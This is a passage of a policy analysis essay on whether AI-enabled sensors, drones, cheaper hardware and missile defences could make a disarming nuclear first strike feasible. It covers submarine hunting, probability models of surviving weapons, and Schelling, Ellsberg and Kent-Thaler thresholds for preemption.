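Even the 77 percent is too favourable to the hunters, because it counts submarines found at any time in those six months. To threaten all five at once, the hunters would have to keep following each submarine they found while they looked for the rest. The operation would also occupy ten attack submarines. The US Navy had only 50 in 2022 and would want them for other jobs in a war. Hunting Russian and Chinese submarines at the same time would take 20.

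### The case for a transparent ocean

Some writers expect cheap sensors and AI to make the oceans "transparent", leaving submarines unable to hide. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main obstacle. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a dense constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes in any weather, and lidar satellites to find even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found.

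Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described a similar possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation. Software would merge data from thousands of sensors with intercepted signals and reports from spies, and might also hack the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines. He doubts this would work but doesn't rule out a brief period in which one side can find the other's submarines.

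No single sensor has to be very good for this argument to hold. Satellites can detect submarines in port, so a hunter could try to follow each one from the moment it leaves instead of searching the whole ocean. China has a similar programme, called Transparent Ocean. It has five layers: seabed sensors, communication buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI system, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain", that would combine the data. Horowitz judges that the programme is still in research and prototyping. Erickson (2026), a specialist on the Chinese navy at the US Naval War College, suspects that combining data in real time is one of the Chinese military's weaknesses.

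Pimpale's case is a forecast, and its weakest part is satellite detection. More satellites would provide more chances to look, but that doesn't help if a slow, deep submarine leaves no detectable trace on the surface. In Chinese simulations, the chance of detecting a wake by radar fell sharply for slow or deep objects and in high winds. Lidar needs clear skies and a lot of power. Clouds cover 50 to 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait on average. Stefanick estimates that a satellite passing over at 7 kilometres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide hull three times. At one joule per pulse, that takes a two-kilowatt laser, while laser weapons start at around ten kilowatts. Any other object of that size would also trigger a detection.

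Underwater drones have trouble following a submarine for long. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone running on hydrogen and oxygen could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, which would take about 12 days, but would last only 29 hours at 19 km/h. A missile submarine can stay submerged for months. China is testing two designs of a drone about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres, but long-range drones today mostly use diesel engines, which are noisy. A small reactor would solve the range problem, but with enough soundproofing as well, the drone's cost would approach that of an attack submarine.

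Drones could take turns, each handing the target to a fresh one. The number needed then depends on how far a drone can signal under water without being detected. Stefanick assumes 10 kilometres, which he considers optimistic, and a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres. With one drone every 10 kilometres, each covers 100 square kilometres, so the attacker needs 100,000 drones on station, plus many more in transit or under repair. The attacker would need 25,000 on station if the signalling range were 20 kilometres, and 400,000 if it were five.

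If AI cut each drone to a tenth of its current price, 100,000 would still cost as much as 10,000 do today. An attacker might need fewer if the drones surfaced to communicate by satellite, but a drone on the surface is easier to spot and may lose track of the submarine.

### When the hunter becomes the target

Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly in bastions, home waters that they defend with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. An attack submarine that enters a bastion to search for them risks being detected itself. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely to detect the intruder in any given hour as the intruder is to detect a missile submarine, the defender has a 75 percent chance of detecting the intruder first.

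A missile submarine that is being trailed can expose its follower by leading it past friendly sensors, a practice Cold War analysts called delousing. It could also use a decoy. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works, but the basic method is simple, since a loudspeaker can play a recording of a real submarine. High-frequency sounds would expose the decoy, but they fade with distance in shallow water.

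AI is likely to help the defender more in these waters. With a seabed array that stays in place for years, the defender can learn the local background noise, and it knows which of its own ships were passing. A visiting submarine has neither advantage. Drones defending a bastion can recharge nearby, report by cable and operate without needing to be quiet.

### Why the answer differs by country

American missile submarines are the hardest to find. They are probably the quietest in the world and can sail straight into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. The same force would need about ten times as long to search an area ten times the size of a bastion, or roughly five years to find each boat with 95 percent confidence. China's growing sensor networks are a bigger problem for American attack submarines, which must operate near its coast. Seif (2026), in *Preserving America’s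 Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, expects these networks to narrow the "stealth margin" near chokepoints but not to make the sea transparent. He was asking for more investment as commander of the US submarine force, so he had good reason to stress the threat. Erickson likewise finds China's submarine hunting much more limited beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

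Russia's newer missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, but Russian ports are easier to watch. Since Finland joined NATO, Russia's most sensitive northern bases have been within 200 kilometres of alliance territory. Russia therefore depends heavily on defending its bastions in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk.

China's six missile submarines are the most exposed of the four fleets. Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, says Chinese military academics worry that American surveillance will detect submarines as they leave port. Longer-range missiles have reduced the problem, because the boats can now hit parts of the United States without leaving home waters. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) explains that protecting the submarines there takes a large share of China's conventional navy.

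Experts disagree about how safe China's current missile submarines are. Erickson expects the next class, the Type 096, to be China's first truly survivable missile submarine, which implies the current ones are not. Stefanick thinks even today's boats would take months to find once at sea. The answer may depend on whether American submarines are already waiting outside Chinese ports when a crisis begins. A retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol, because it could not be sure of finding them later.

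Britain has only four missile submarines. The 2009 collision suggests they can hide in the open Atlantic. But if only one is on patrol and the rest are in port, where satellites can see them, a rival could threaten Britain's entire nuclear force by following that one boat.

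## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to destroy silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers at nearly the same moment. An attacker that was good at hunting each kind of weapon could still fail, because the few weapons it missed could destroy the attacker's cities.

### How many weapons survive

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99 percent, one weapon survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 percent.

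| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | Chance that two or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The last column matters because some attackers might accept a strike that leaves a few weapons intact. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics see little point in destroying 90 percent of an arsenal, since the rest could still devastate the attacker. US governments have long held a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. If an attacker would accept up to two survivors, a 99 percent success rate gives it a 92 percent chance of an acceptable result. With a 95 percent success rate, accepting two survivors raises that chance only to 12 percent.

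Winter-Levy says a missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed one submarine could be worse for the attacker than one that missed dozens of missile trucks.

The attacker would also need to know its own success rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is at least 99 percent, it would need about 300 realistic trials in a row without a miss. For 99.9 percent, it would need about 3,000. A navy can practise following submarines in peacetime, but it doesn't learn about the ones it never detected, and nobody can rehearse the whole strike against the real target. Horowitz adds that people often overrate new technologies. An adviser might therefore promise a leader a 99 percent success rate when the true rate was 90 percent.

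### When failures share a cause

These calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but real failures often have a common cause. A software fault could make the attacker mistake every decoy of one type for a real launcher. If the plan leaked, the defender could move all its launchers out of their garrisons the night before. If the defender detected the attack, it could fire all its silo missiles at once.

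Suppose an attack on 100 weapons has a 90 percent chance of going to plan, in which case the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon. In the other 10 percent of cases, a shared failure lowers that chance to 59 percent for every weapon. The average chance of destroying each weapon is still 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 is about 33 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if failures were independent. There is also a 10 percent chance that about 41 weapons survive, which would almost never happen if failures were independent.

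So the 0.6 percent figure doesn't prove that a disarming strike is hopeless, even for an attacker that averages 95 percent. But an attacker relying on a plan like this one would run a 10 percent risk of retaliation with about 40 weapons.

### The argument from cost

Pimpale expects AI to make submarine-hunting satellites and drones affordable, and applies the same reasoning to the whole arsenal. An attacker would have to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

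In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines an attack between 2032 and 2038, when either the United States or China has a large lead in AI. He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and most submarines are in port, so the attacker has to search only for the few at sea. Missiles fired from close by could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make the attack easier for a leader to contemplate.

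AI would make this affordable by doing most of the design, engineering and paperwork. As evidence, Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. He also points to star trackers, sensors that measure which way a satellite is facing. One can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover the cost of design and testing from a small number of sales.

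These figures fall short of the tenfold saving Pimpale forecasts. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, the two companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they spend now. To cut spending to a tenth, they would also have to reduce production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some savings in production, because it employs many engineers and uses overpriced components. He expects larger savings in defence, where contractors pay extra for documentation and staff with security clearances.

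The star tracker also shows how much mass production would save without AI. A company building tens of thousands of identical satellites would spread the design costs across all of them anyway. Most of the remaining cost would be for materials, factories and launches, which cheap intellectual labour reduces less.

### Locating every weapon

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, conclude that AI probably won't end deterrence. They examine three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability: finding and destroying every weapon, disabling the command network, and building missile defences strong enough to stop retaliation.

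They accept that AI will help locate weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that training software to recognise mobile launchers should be feasible, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. A smaller search area would also take fewer warheads to bombard.

But the defender has cheap ways to enlarge that area again. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys, order crews to transmit less, or make launchers drive faster. In a crisis, it could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. Netting and decoys don't require advanced AI, so even a country far behind in AI could use them.

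This argument is weaker when applied to a surprise attack in peacetime, when launchers are parked at known bases. A defender could keep more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea, but it would have to do so all the time, which would be expensive and increase the risk of accidents. Deterrence might then depend on how long a government was willing to keep up those patrols without a crisis.

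### AI that helps the defender hide

Edward Geist, an analyst at RAND, goes further in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), arguing that better sensors and computers cannot be relied on to reveal everything. In a review of the book, also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) explains two reasons for this.

An attacker's targeting data may be wrong, and the defender may have falsified it. To use doubtful data, an analyst needs a theory, drawn from outside the data, of which reports to trust. If the defender puts a dummy truck in a forest and broadcasts fake radio traffic from it, a hundred more sensors may only make the attacker more confident in the mistake. A wrong theory is also a likely cause of simultaneous failures, because it would lead the attacker to misjudge many targets at once.

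Geist's other reason is mathematical. In the hardest cases, the computing time needed to tell launchers from decoys grows faster than anyone can add computers. If 20 objects could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million combinations. With 100 objects there are about 10³⁰. More data rules out many of these combinations, but checking it against everything else takes more computing.

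Lin points out that this result covers the worst case, and ordinary cases may be manageable. Programs can also find approximate answers much faster. This makes the mathematical argument less convincing than the one about deception, since an attacker needs only the launchers' positions, not a perfect picture of the battlefield. But an approximate answer that misses a few launchers is much less useful for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle, and a clever defender would try to create the hard cases.

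AI could help do that. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines". *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, explains them as systems that combine deepfakes, imitation signals and radar deception. *Military Deception*, a 2019 essay in War on the Rocks, gives the example of slipping fake messages into real signals traffic, so that an enemy's software has fewer genuine examples to learn from.

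The defender has an important advantage. According to Lin, it knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test many countermeasures against a simulated attack. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. The defender also needs to hide only part of its force, because the attacker has to find nearly all of it. Russia and China have the most to gain from this advantage because they have large territories for their missile trucks and defended waters for their submarines.

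Nuclear forces are easier to find when they are small and start from a few known places, such as North Korea's launchers or a submarine leaving a port under surveillance. They are also easier to find when their owner doesn't realise how much the other side can see. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt to American tracking between the 1960s and 1980s. The United States gained an advantage for a time, though never enough for a disarming strike. Geist is probably right that defenders will respond, but they may be slow to do so.

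### Disabling the command network

Cutting the command network would cause a shared failure on the defender's side, since it could stop all the surviving weapons at once.

States have prepared for this possibility. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and fixed and mobile command centres. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that some American, Russian and Chinese command bunkers are at least 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so better targeting doesn't help against them. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to launch if an attack has destroyed the country.

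In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), Goldstein and Salib (2025) note that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology and not connected to networks, so even a very capable AI could not hack them directly. Such an AI might still be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would have to keep its access secret, because a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would also have to rehearse on a model of a secret network it only partly understood.

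Pimpale doesn't rely on hacking either. He thinks attackers are unlikely to break into warning systems, but that AI could help them delay a response or make leaders doubt a warning. That narrows the disagreement. A delay might keep silo missiles from launching before they are hit, but it doesn't destroy a submarine at sea. The attacker still has to find the submarine before communications return or its commander acts alone.

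### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence raises a first strike's chance of success more than any plausible improvement in finding weapons. In the earlier example, each of 100 weapons has a 5 percent chance of surviving. If each survivor fires one warhead and a defence stops 90 percent of the missiles launched, each weapon has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through. The chance that none does is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 percent, compared with 0.6 percent without the defence.

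No existing defence comes close to that against a large attack. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, but 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent. One surviving submarine could launch many more than 11 warheads.

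Pimpale therefore proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. So many are needed in orbit partly because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and most would be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile took off. The United States has already started in this direction. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that in January 2025 Trump announced the Golden Dome, a large expansion of air and missile defences.

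Whether such a defence would work depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the arms race. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. But he forecasts only a tenfold reduction, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. That would help the defence a great deal, but would not give it the large advantage he describes.

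Decoys shift the cost ratio back in the missile's favour, because they cost much less than real warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think machine learning could help tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on the enemy's decoys. The enemy would hide that data, and might stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it. Missiles can also arrive from unexpected directions or attack the defences first. A state facing a perfect missile shield might deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as a torpedo or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

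Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. If AI cut the cost to $350 billion, the United States could easily afford it and North Korea would have reason to worry, but Russia's much larger arsenal would still overwhelm the system.

### Can the defender adapt in time?

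Pimpale accepts that defenders can build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly, and his critics accept that AI could create dangerous periods of vulnerability. They disagree mainly about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast a threatened state can respond. If the attacker is faster, the defender may be vulnerable for a time, even though it could eventually have countered the threat.

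Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build what it needs for a disarming first strike in two to five years. He expects the attacker to stay ahead because its AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise another.

AI is improving faster than he assumed, at least in software. He says the models of 2026 can do programming tasks that take a person an hour, and expects models to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s. As of December 2026, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. If his argument fails, it probably won't be because AI is too slow at intellectual work.

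Hardware is harder to speed up. As Pimpale acknowledges, the parts of a project that AI doesn't accelerate limit how fast the whole can go (Amdahl's law). If testing, manufacturing and launching take up half of a ten-year programme, it would still take five years even if AI did all the design work instantly. Armed forces also have to test new systems, train people and rewrite their plans, which Winter-Levy, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says usually takes much longer than the technical breakthrough.

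The size of the American lead in AI may matter even more than the speed of progress. Pimpale puts the current lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished a two-to-five-year building programme. He expects the lead to grow, because AI will help develop better AI and governments will guard their secrets more closely.

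Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that one country will get far enough ahead in AI to dominate its rivals. They argue that this may require being many steps ahead, not just one, and that followers can catch up by copying or stealing the leader's model. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on freely available models several years behind the best, but at present the best freely available models are only months behind. A gap that small would help Russia design countermeasures, although it would still have to build them.

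Some of those countermeasures are quick. A government can move launchers out of garrison within days and add netting and decoys soon afterwards, though new submarines take many years. States are also enlarging their arsenals for other reasons. Perry World House reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced plans in March 2026 to build more French nuclear weapons. Pimpale replies that a country without advanced AI could end up spending more on each new silo than the attacker spends to defeat it, but this applies much less to netting or to moving launchers at night.

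Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and could respond, but Winter-Levy warns that they might not notice better software for analysing intelligence that a state already collects. Such software could make the United States much better at finding Chinese launchers without any new satellites or aircraft. This is the most plausible way for an opportunity for a first strike to arise suddenly. However, the software would not provide the missile defence that Pimpale's plan depends on, so an attacker would have to accept whatever retaliation came from the weapons it missed.

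## When does fear for the deterrent lead to preemption?

A disarming strike on Russia or China would be very hard to carry out, but either government may fear one anyway, and that fear could start a war neither side wants. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling pictures a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot only because he fears the householder will.

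The danger would largely disappear if shooting first brought no advantage. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* quotes Schelling's example of two duellists who are each certain to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim. They would have "no advantage in jumping the gun", so neither would much expect the other to do it. Two countries with secure second-strike capabilities are in much the same position, though better sensors could restore the advantage of striking first.

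### The threshold for striking first

Suppose a country would suffer losses of C1 if it struck first, mostly from retaliation by the weapons its attack missed, and losses of C2 if the enemy struck first. Peace brings no losses. If the country's leaders believe there is a probability *q* that the enemy will attack, the expected loss from waiting is *q* × C2. Striking first has the smaller expected loss when *q* is greater than C1/C2.

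If C2 is 100 and C1 is 60, leaders would have to think an enemy attack more than 60 percent likely before preemption made sense. If better sensors let them destroy more of the enemy's weapons and so cut C1 to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 percent, even if the enemy's intentions had not changed.

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He used a more general version that allows for a bad peace. If P is the harm from peace, the threshold is (C1 − P)/(C2 − P). If a country is losing a conventional war and expects a harm of 20 from defeat, its threshold is 50 percent when C1 is 60 and C2 is 100. If C1 is 20, the threshold is zero, because striking first would be no worse than losing the conventional war.

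Ellsberg also looked at how much worse striking first appears than waiting. If leaders think an attack is 10 percent likely, waiting has an expected loss of 10. The gap is then 50 if the loss from striking first, C1, is 60, but only 10 if C1 is 20. A setback abroad or an ambiguous radar report could close the smaller gap. Ellsberg expected leaders to take more care over false alarms and unauthorised actions when the gap was large.

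### How one side's fear raises the other's

Each government has to guess how afraid the other is. Schelling asked whether this guessing could have a "multiplier" effect, turning a small initial chance of attack into a large one.

In an invented example, two governments each start out seeing a 10 percent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. If each percentage point in one government's estimate adds half a point to the other's, both estimates rise from 10 percent to 15, then 17.5, and eventually approach 20. If each point adds 0.8 of a point, they approach 50.

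With thresholds of 60 percent, neither the weaker nor the stronger feedback would give either government reason to strike. With thresholds of 20 percent, the weaker feedback would bring both governments to the threshold, and the stronger feedback would take them well past it. Low thresholds also strengthen the feedback, because a frightened rival with a low threshold is more likely to strike. Ellsberg therefore thought the interaction mattered most when both sides had low thresholds.

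A new weapon can lower both thresholds at once. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy nearly all of them in a surprise attack, so they would barely reduce its gain from striking first. They would be much more effective in an American first strike. Deploying them would raise the Soviet Union's C2, lower the United States' C1, and give Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack.

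Satellites and drones that hunt mobile launchers could have the same effect if an enemy could jam or destroy them in the opening minutes of a war. They would then be far more useful to the side that struck first.

### Kent and Thaler's index

Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general who worked at RAND, disliked the usual test of deterrence, which was whether the Soviet Union would be better off attacking than keeping the peace. This test left out the possibility that Soviet leaders expected an American attack. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and perhaps was hit. Kent and David Thaler turned this comparison into a single number the following year, in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

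Kent gave the formula in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The index is C1/C2 for the United States multiplied by C1/C2 for the Soviet Union, which equals the product of the two thresholds in the simple model. If both sides have a threshold of 60 percent, the index is 0.36, and if both have a threshold of 20 percent, it is 0.04. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first.

Kent and Thaler defined each side's cost as the share of its own assets that is destroyed plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's assets that survives. These assets include people, war industry, some of the armed forces and the national leadership. If both sides lost 70 percent of their assets, each side's cost would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. They estimated the damage from curves that flatten as the number of weapons rises, because an attacker hits the most valuable targets first. They calculated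 that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 percent of the American assets but only about 55 percent of the Soviet ones, which were more spread out.

Kent and colleagues found no serious instability between the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s. They also found that cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability, because stability depends more on the type of weapon and how it is based than on the total number. A treaty that left each side with fewer submarines, for example, would reduce stability unless a larger share of them stayed at sea.

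The product of the two thresholds does not show which side has the stronger reason to strike. The table applies Kent and Thaler's cost formula to two hypothetical countries, one of which can destroy most of the other's nuclear force.

| | Damage to stronger country | Damage to weaker country | Cost to stronger country | Cost to weaker country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger country strikes first | 10% | 90% | 0.13 | 1.17 |
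| Weaker country strikes first | 50% | 90% | 0.53 | 1.05 |

The stronger country's threshold is 0.13/0.53, or about 25 percent, while the weaker country's is 1.05/1.17, or about 90 percent. The index is 0.22, the same as for two equal countries with thresholds of 47 percent each.

So the country with the vulnerable deterrent has the least to gain from preemption. It will suffer 90 percent damage either way, because it cannot destroy enough of the stronger country's weapons to protect itself. Striking first only lets it use weapons it would otherwise lose. North Korea, and to a lesser extent China, is in roughly this position relative to the United States, whose submarines neither can find in the open ocean.

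The stronger country has more reason to preempt, especially if it thinks the weaker one is frightened enough to use its weapons before losing them. To justify preempting, its leaders would need to believe only that the weaker country was more than 25 percent likely to attack. The weaker country could also lower its own C1 if it could destroy the ports and air bases from which the stronger one would attack.

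### Why belief matters more than capability

Leaders act on their estimates of *q*, C1 and C2, and they may be wrong about all three. Suppose a government thinks an enemy attack is 30 percent likely, and its advisers estimate that striking first would bring a loss of 20. The expected loss from waiting is 30, so the government strikes. But the software behind the advice has mistaken decoys for launchers, and the loss from striking first is really 60. With accurate advice the government would have waited, because striking first would have made sense only if an enemy attack were more than 60 percent likely.

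The side that fears attack also reacts to what it believes about its enemy's capabilities, whether or not the belief is correct. If an American admiral believed the Chinese simulation in which only one submarine in 20 escaped detection, the United States might start to doubt its deterrent even though no Chinese system could find its submarines. If the United States secretly became much better at finding Chinese launchers, China would feel no less safe, though American leaders might be more tempted to strike.

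A government cannot easily correct a rival's exaggerated fear for its deterrent. A navy cannot prove that it is unable to find submarines, and it would have to reveal its methods to try. Public boasting makes the problem worse, because claims that impress a domestic audience or a budget committee also reach the rival's intelligence service.

Kent treated first-strike stability as one part of crisis stability, which also depends on stress, bad information and misjudged intentions. He did not think anyone could quantify those other factors, and he left them out of his index. A good score for two arsenals is therefore little help in predicting what a badly informed leader would do with them.

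### Confidence and risky uses of AI

Horowitz argues that what a government would gain from automation depends on its confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. A government that expects its submarines to survive any attack can tolerate slow warning systems run by people. One that thinks it could lose its whole force in minutes may accept a less reliable system because it is faster.

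He suggests this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of the nuclear system, while Russia has been interested in uncrewed submarines and bombers. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting. An autocrat who doubts the loyalty of the armed forces might also want fewer people between the order and the launch.

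Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to be too high at first. After accidents and disappointments, trust may fall too low, even as the technology improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, kept muzzle-loading rifles after breech-loading and repeating rifles had matured. With enough experience, users come to trust the technology about as much as its reliability justifies.

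The early overconfidence raises the risk of preemption most, because leaders who overrate their surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. With too little trust, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz adds that a little undeserved distrust could still be useful in missile warning, because it would encourage people to check.

Armed forces may not reach the stage of well-founded trust soon, because people learn how far to trust a system by using it for years, and AI models now change every few months. Officers may trust a new model too much while still distrusting an old one.

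Horowitz concedes that there isn't enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Some known facts fit his thesis poorly. The United States has the submarines that are hardest to find, yet it keeps the option of launching its silo missiles on warning. Russia is developing the Poseidon torpedo even though it has the world's largest nuclear stockpile. Horowitz attributes this to perceived conventional weakness, which is plausible, but an explanation that allows any kind of insecurity as a cause is hard to disprove.

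He also suggests that insecure states would be less willing to promise to keep humans in control of launches. China made that promise in November 2024, although its force was much less secure than the American one. But a promise nobody can verify is easy to make, so this is only weak evidence against him.

### What a frightened government can do short of attack

In the simple model, leaders can only strike or wait. A real government that fears for its deterrent can also build more weapons, move the ones it has, or change the rules for firing them. These steps are much more likely than an attack, and some make an attack less likely.

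China's silos may be an example. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects China to have built 350 new silos by the 2030s. Using a model that Wu Riqiang published in 2020, it calculates that China should not currently expect any silo to survive an American first strike. Even if China loaded all its new silos with armed missiles over the next decade, only two or three would survive.

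More of the mobile launchers would survive if China dispersed them before an attack. On high alert in the 2030s, up to 22 might survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total. All these figures depend on assumptions about the accuracy of American weapons and how often sensors would find a launcher.

Attacking the silos would still use up American warheads. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, and CSIS assumes it would keep half of them in reserve against Russia, leaving 885. Aiming two at each of China's 343 intercontinental missile silos would take 686, which leaves 199 for all other targets. American planners also could not be sure that Russia would stay out of the war. This is close to Schelling's argument that a large number of missiles can be safer than a small one.

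Analysts can only infer whether China built the silos out of fear for its deterrent. CSIS cites Chinese strategists' growing concern about American non-nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that other experts think China is seeking status or even nuclear superiority. Silos are a poor choice for a country that mainly wants its missiles to survive an attack. They make more sense if China was in a hurry, or if it plans to fire the missiles before they are hit.

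#### Launch on warning

Launch on warning raises the enemy's C1. It could make China's silos a real deterrent, but CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. It also requires leaders to act within minutes, so they lose much of their freedom to doubt an alarm. Schelling wanted secure forces to give leaders that freedom.

A government that adopts this practice may therefore become less afraid of a disarming strike and more likely to start a war by mistake. If its rival expects a false alarm to trigger a launch, the rival will raise its own estimate of *q*.

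#### Early dispersal

Kent and Thaler calculated that putting nuclear forces on alert makes war less likely, though many people assume the opposite. Sending submarines to sea and mobile missiles out of their garrisons makes them harder to destroy, so the enemy gains less by striking first, and the owner loses less by waiting. According to Kent's RAND memoir, they recommended that both superpowers treat early dispersal in a crisis as stabilising.

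The index measures forces once they are in position, but the danger may be greatest while they are moving. Suppose a rival has a threshold of 20 percent while the launchers are parked, and thinks an attack is 10 percent likely. Dispersal will raise its threshold to 60 percent, but seeing the launchers leave their garrisons raises its estimate of an attack to 30 percent. Both sides are safer once the launchers have dispersed, but during the hours when they are leaving, the rival's estimate is above its threshold. Drones and satellites that detect the movement sooner would give the rival more time to act during those hours.

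Kent preferred forces that are always hard to destroy, because nobody has to decide in a crisis to protect them. Submarines already on patrol meet that standard, unlike launchers in garages.

#### What North Korea may have learned from Iran

38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, considers what North Korea might conclude from American and Israeli attacks on Iranian launchers. It found no public North Korean comment on this, so it infers its conclusions from the country's situation and earlier statements.

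38 North expects North Korea to add launchers and decoys, and perhaps to spread its missiles across many small bunkers instead of a few large ones. North Korea may also be more tempted to send launchers into the field early in a crisis, or whenever American forces gather in the region. The United States or South Korea could see that as escalation.

American preparations for the Iran war took about a month, and similar build-ups preceded the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. North Korea already tends to treat American reinforcements, even for exercises, as possible preparation for an attack. According to 38 North, these recent cases may give North Korea more incentive to act before the reinforcements are complete and to hit the bases that would receive them.

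Preemption could serve a real military purpose for a weaker country such as North Korea. An attack on ports and airfields in South Korea and Japan could reduce the conventional force it would face. The attack would not stop American nuclear retaliation, so Kim Jong Un would strike first only if he thought a major attack on North Korea was almost certain or expected the United States to hold back.

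Fear for the leadership adds to the pressure. South Korea has openly prepared since at least 2016 to strike North Korea's leaders, and Israel and the United States have since killed senior Iranian leaders and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. 38 North expects North Korea to update its plans for fighting on if its headquarters are destroyed. The country already speaks of "preempting preemption" and of near-automatic retaliation if its leaders come under attack.

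Pre-delegation would address that fear by giving local commanders permission to launch in advance, so that killing Kim would no longer prevent retaliation. But more people could then start a nuclear war by misreading a conventional attack, and an American president would have to account for that when estimating *q*.

#### Defences that protect missiles

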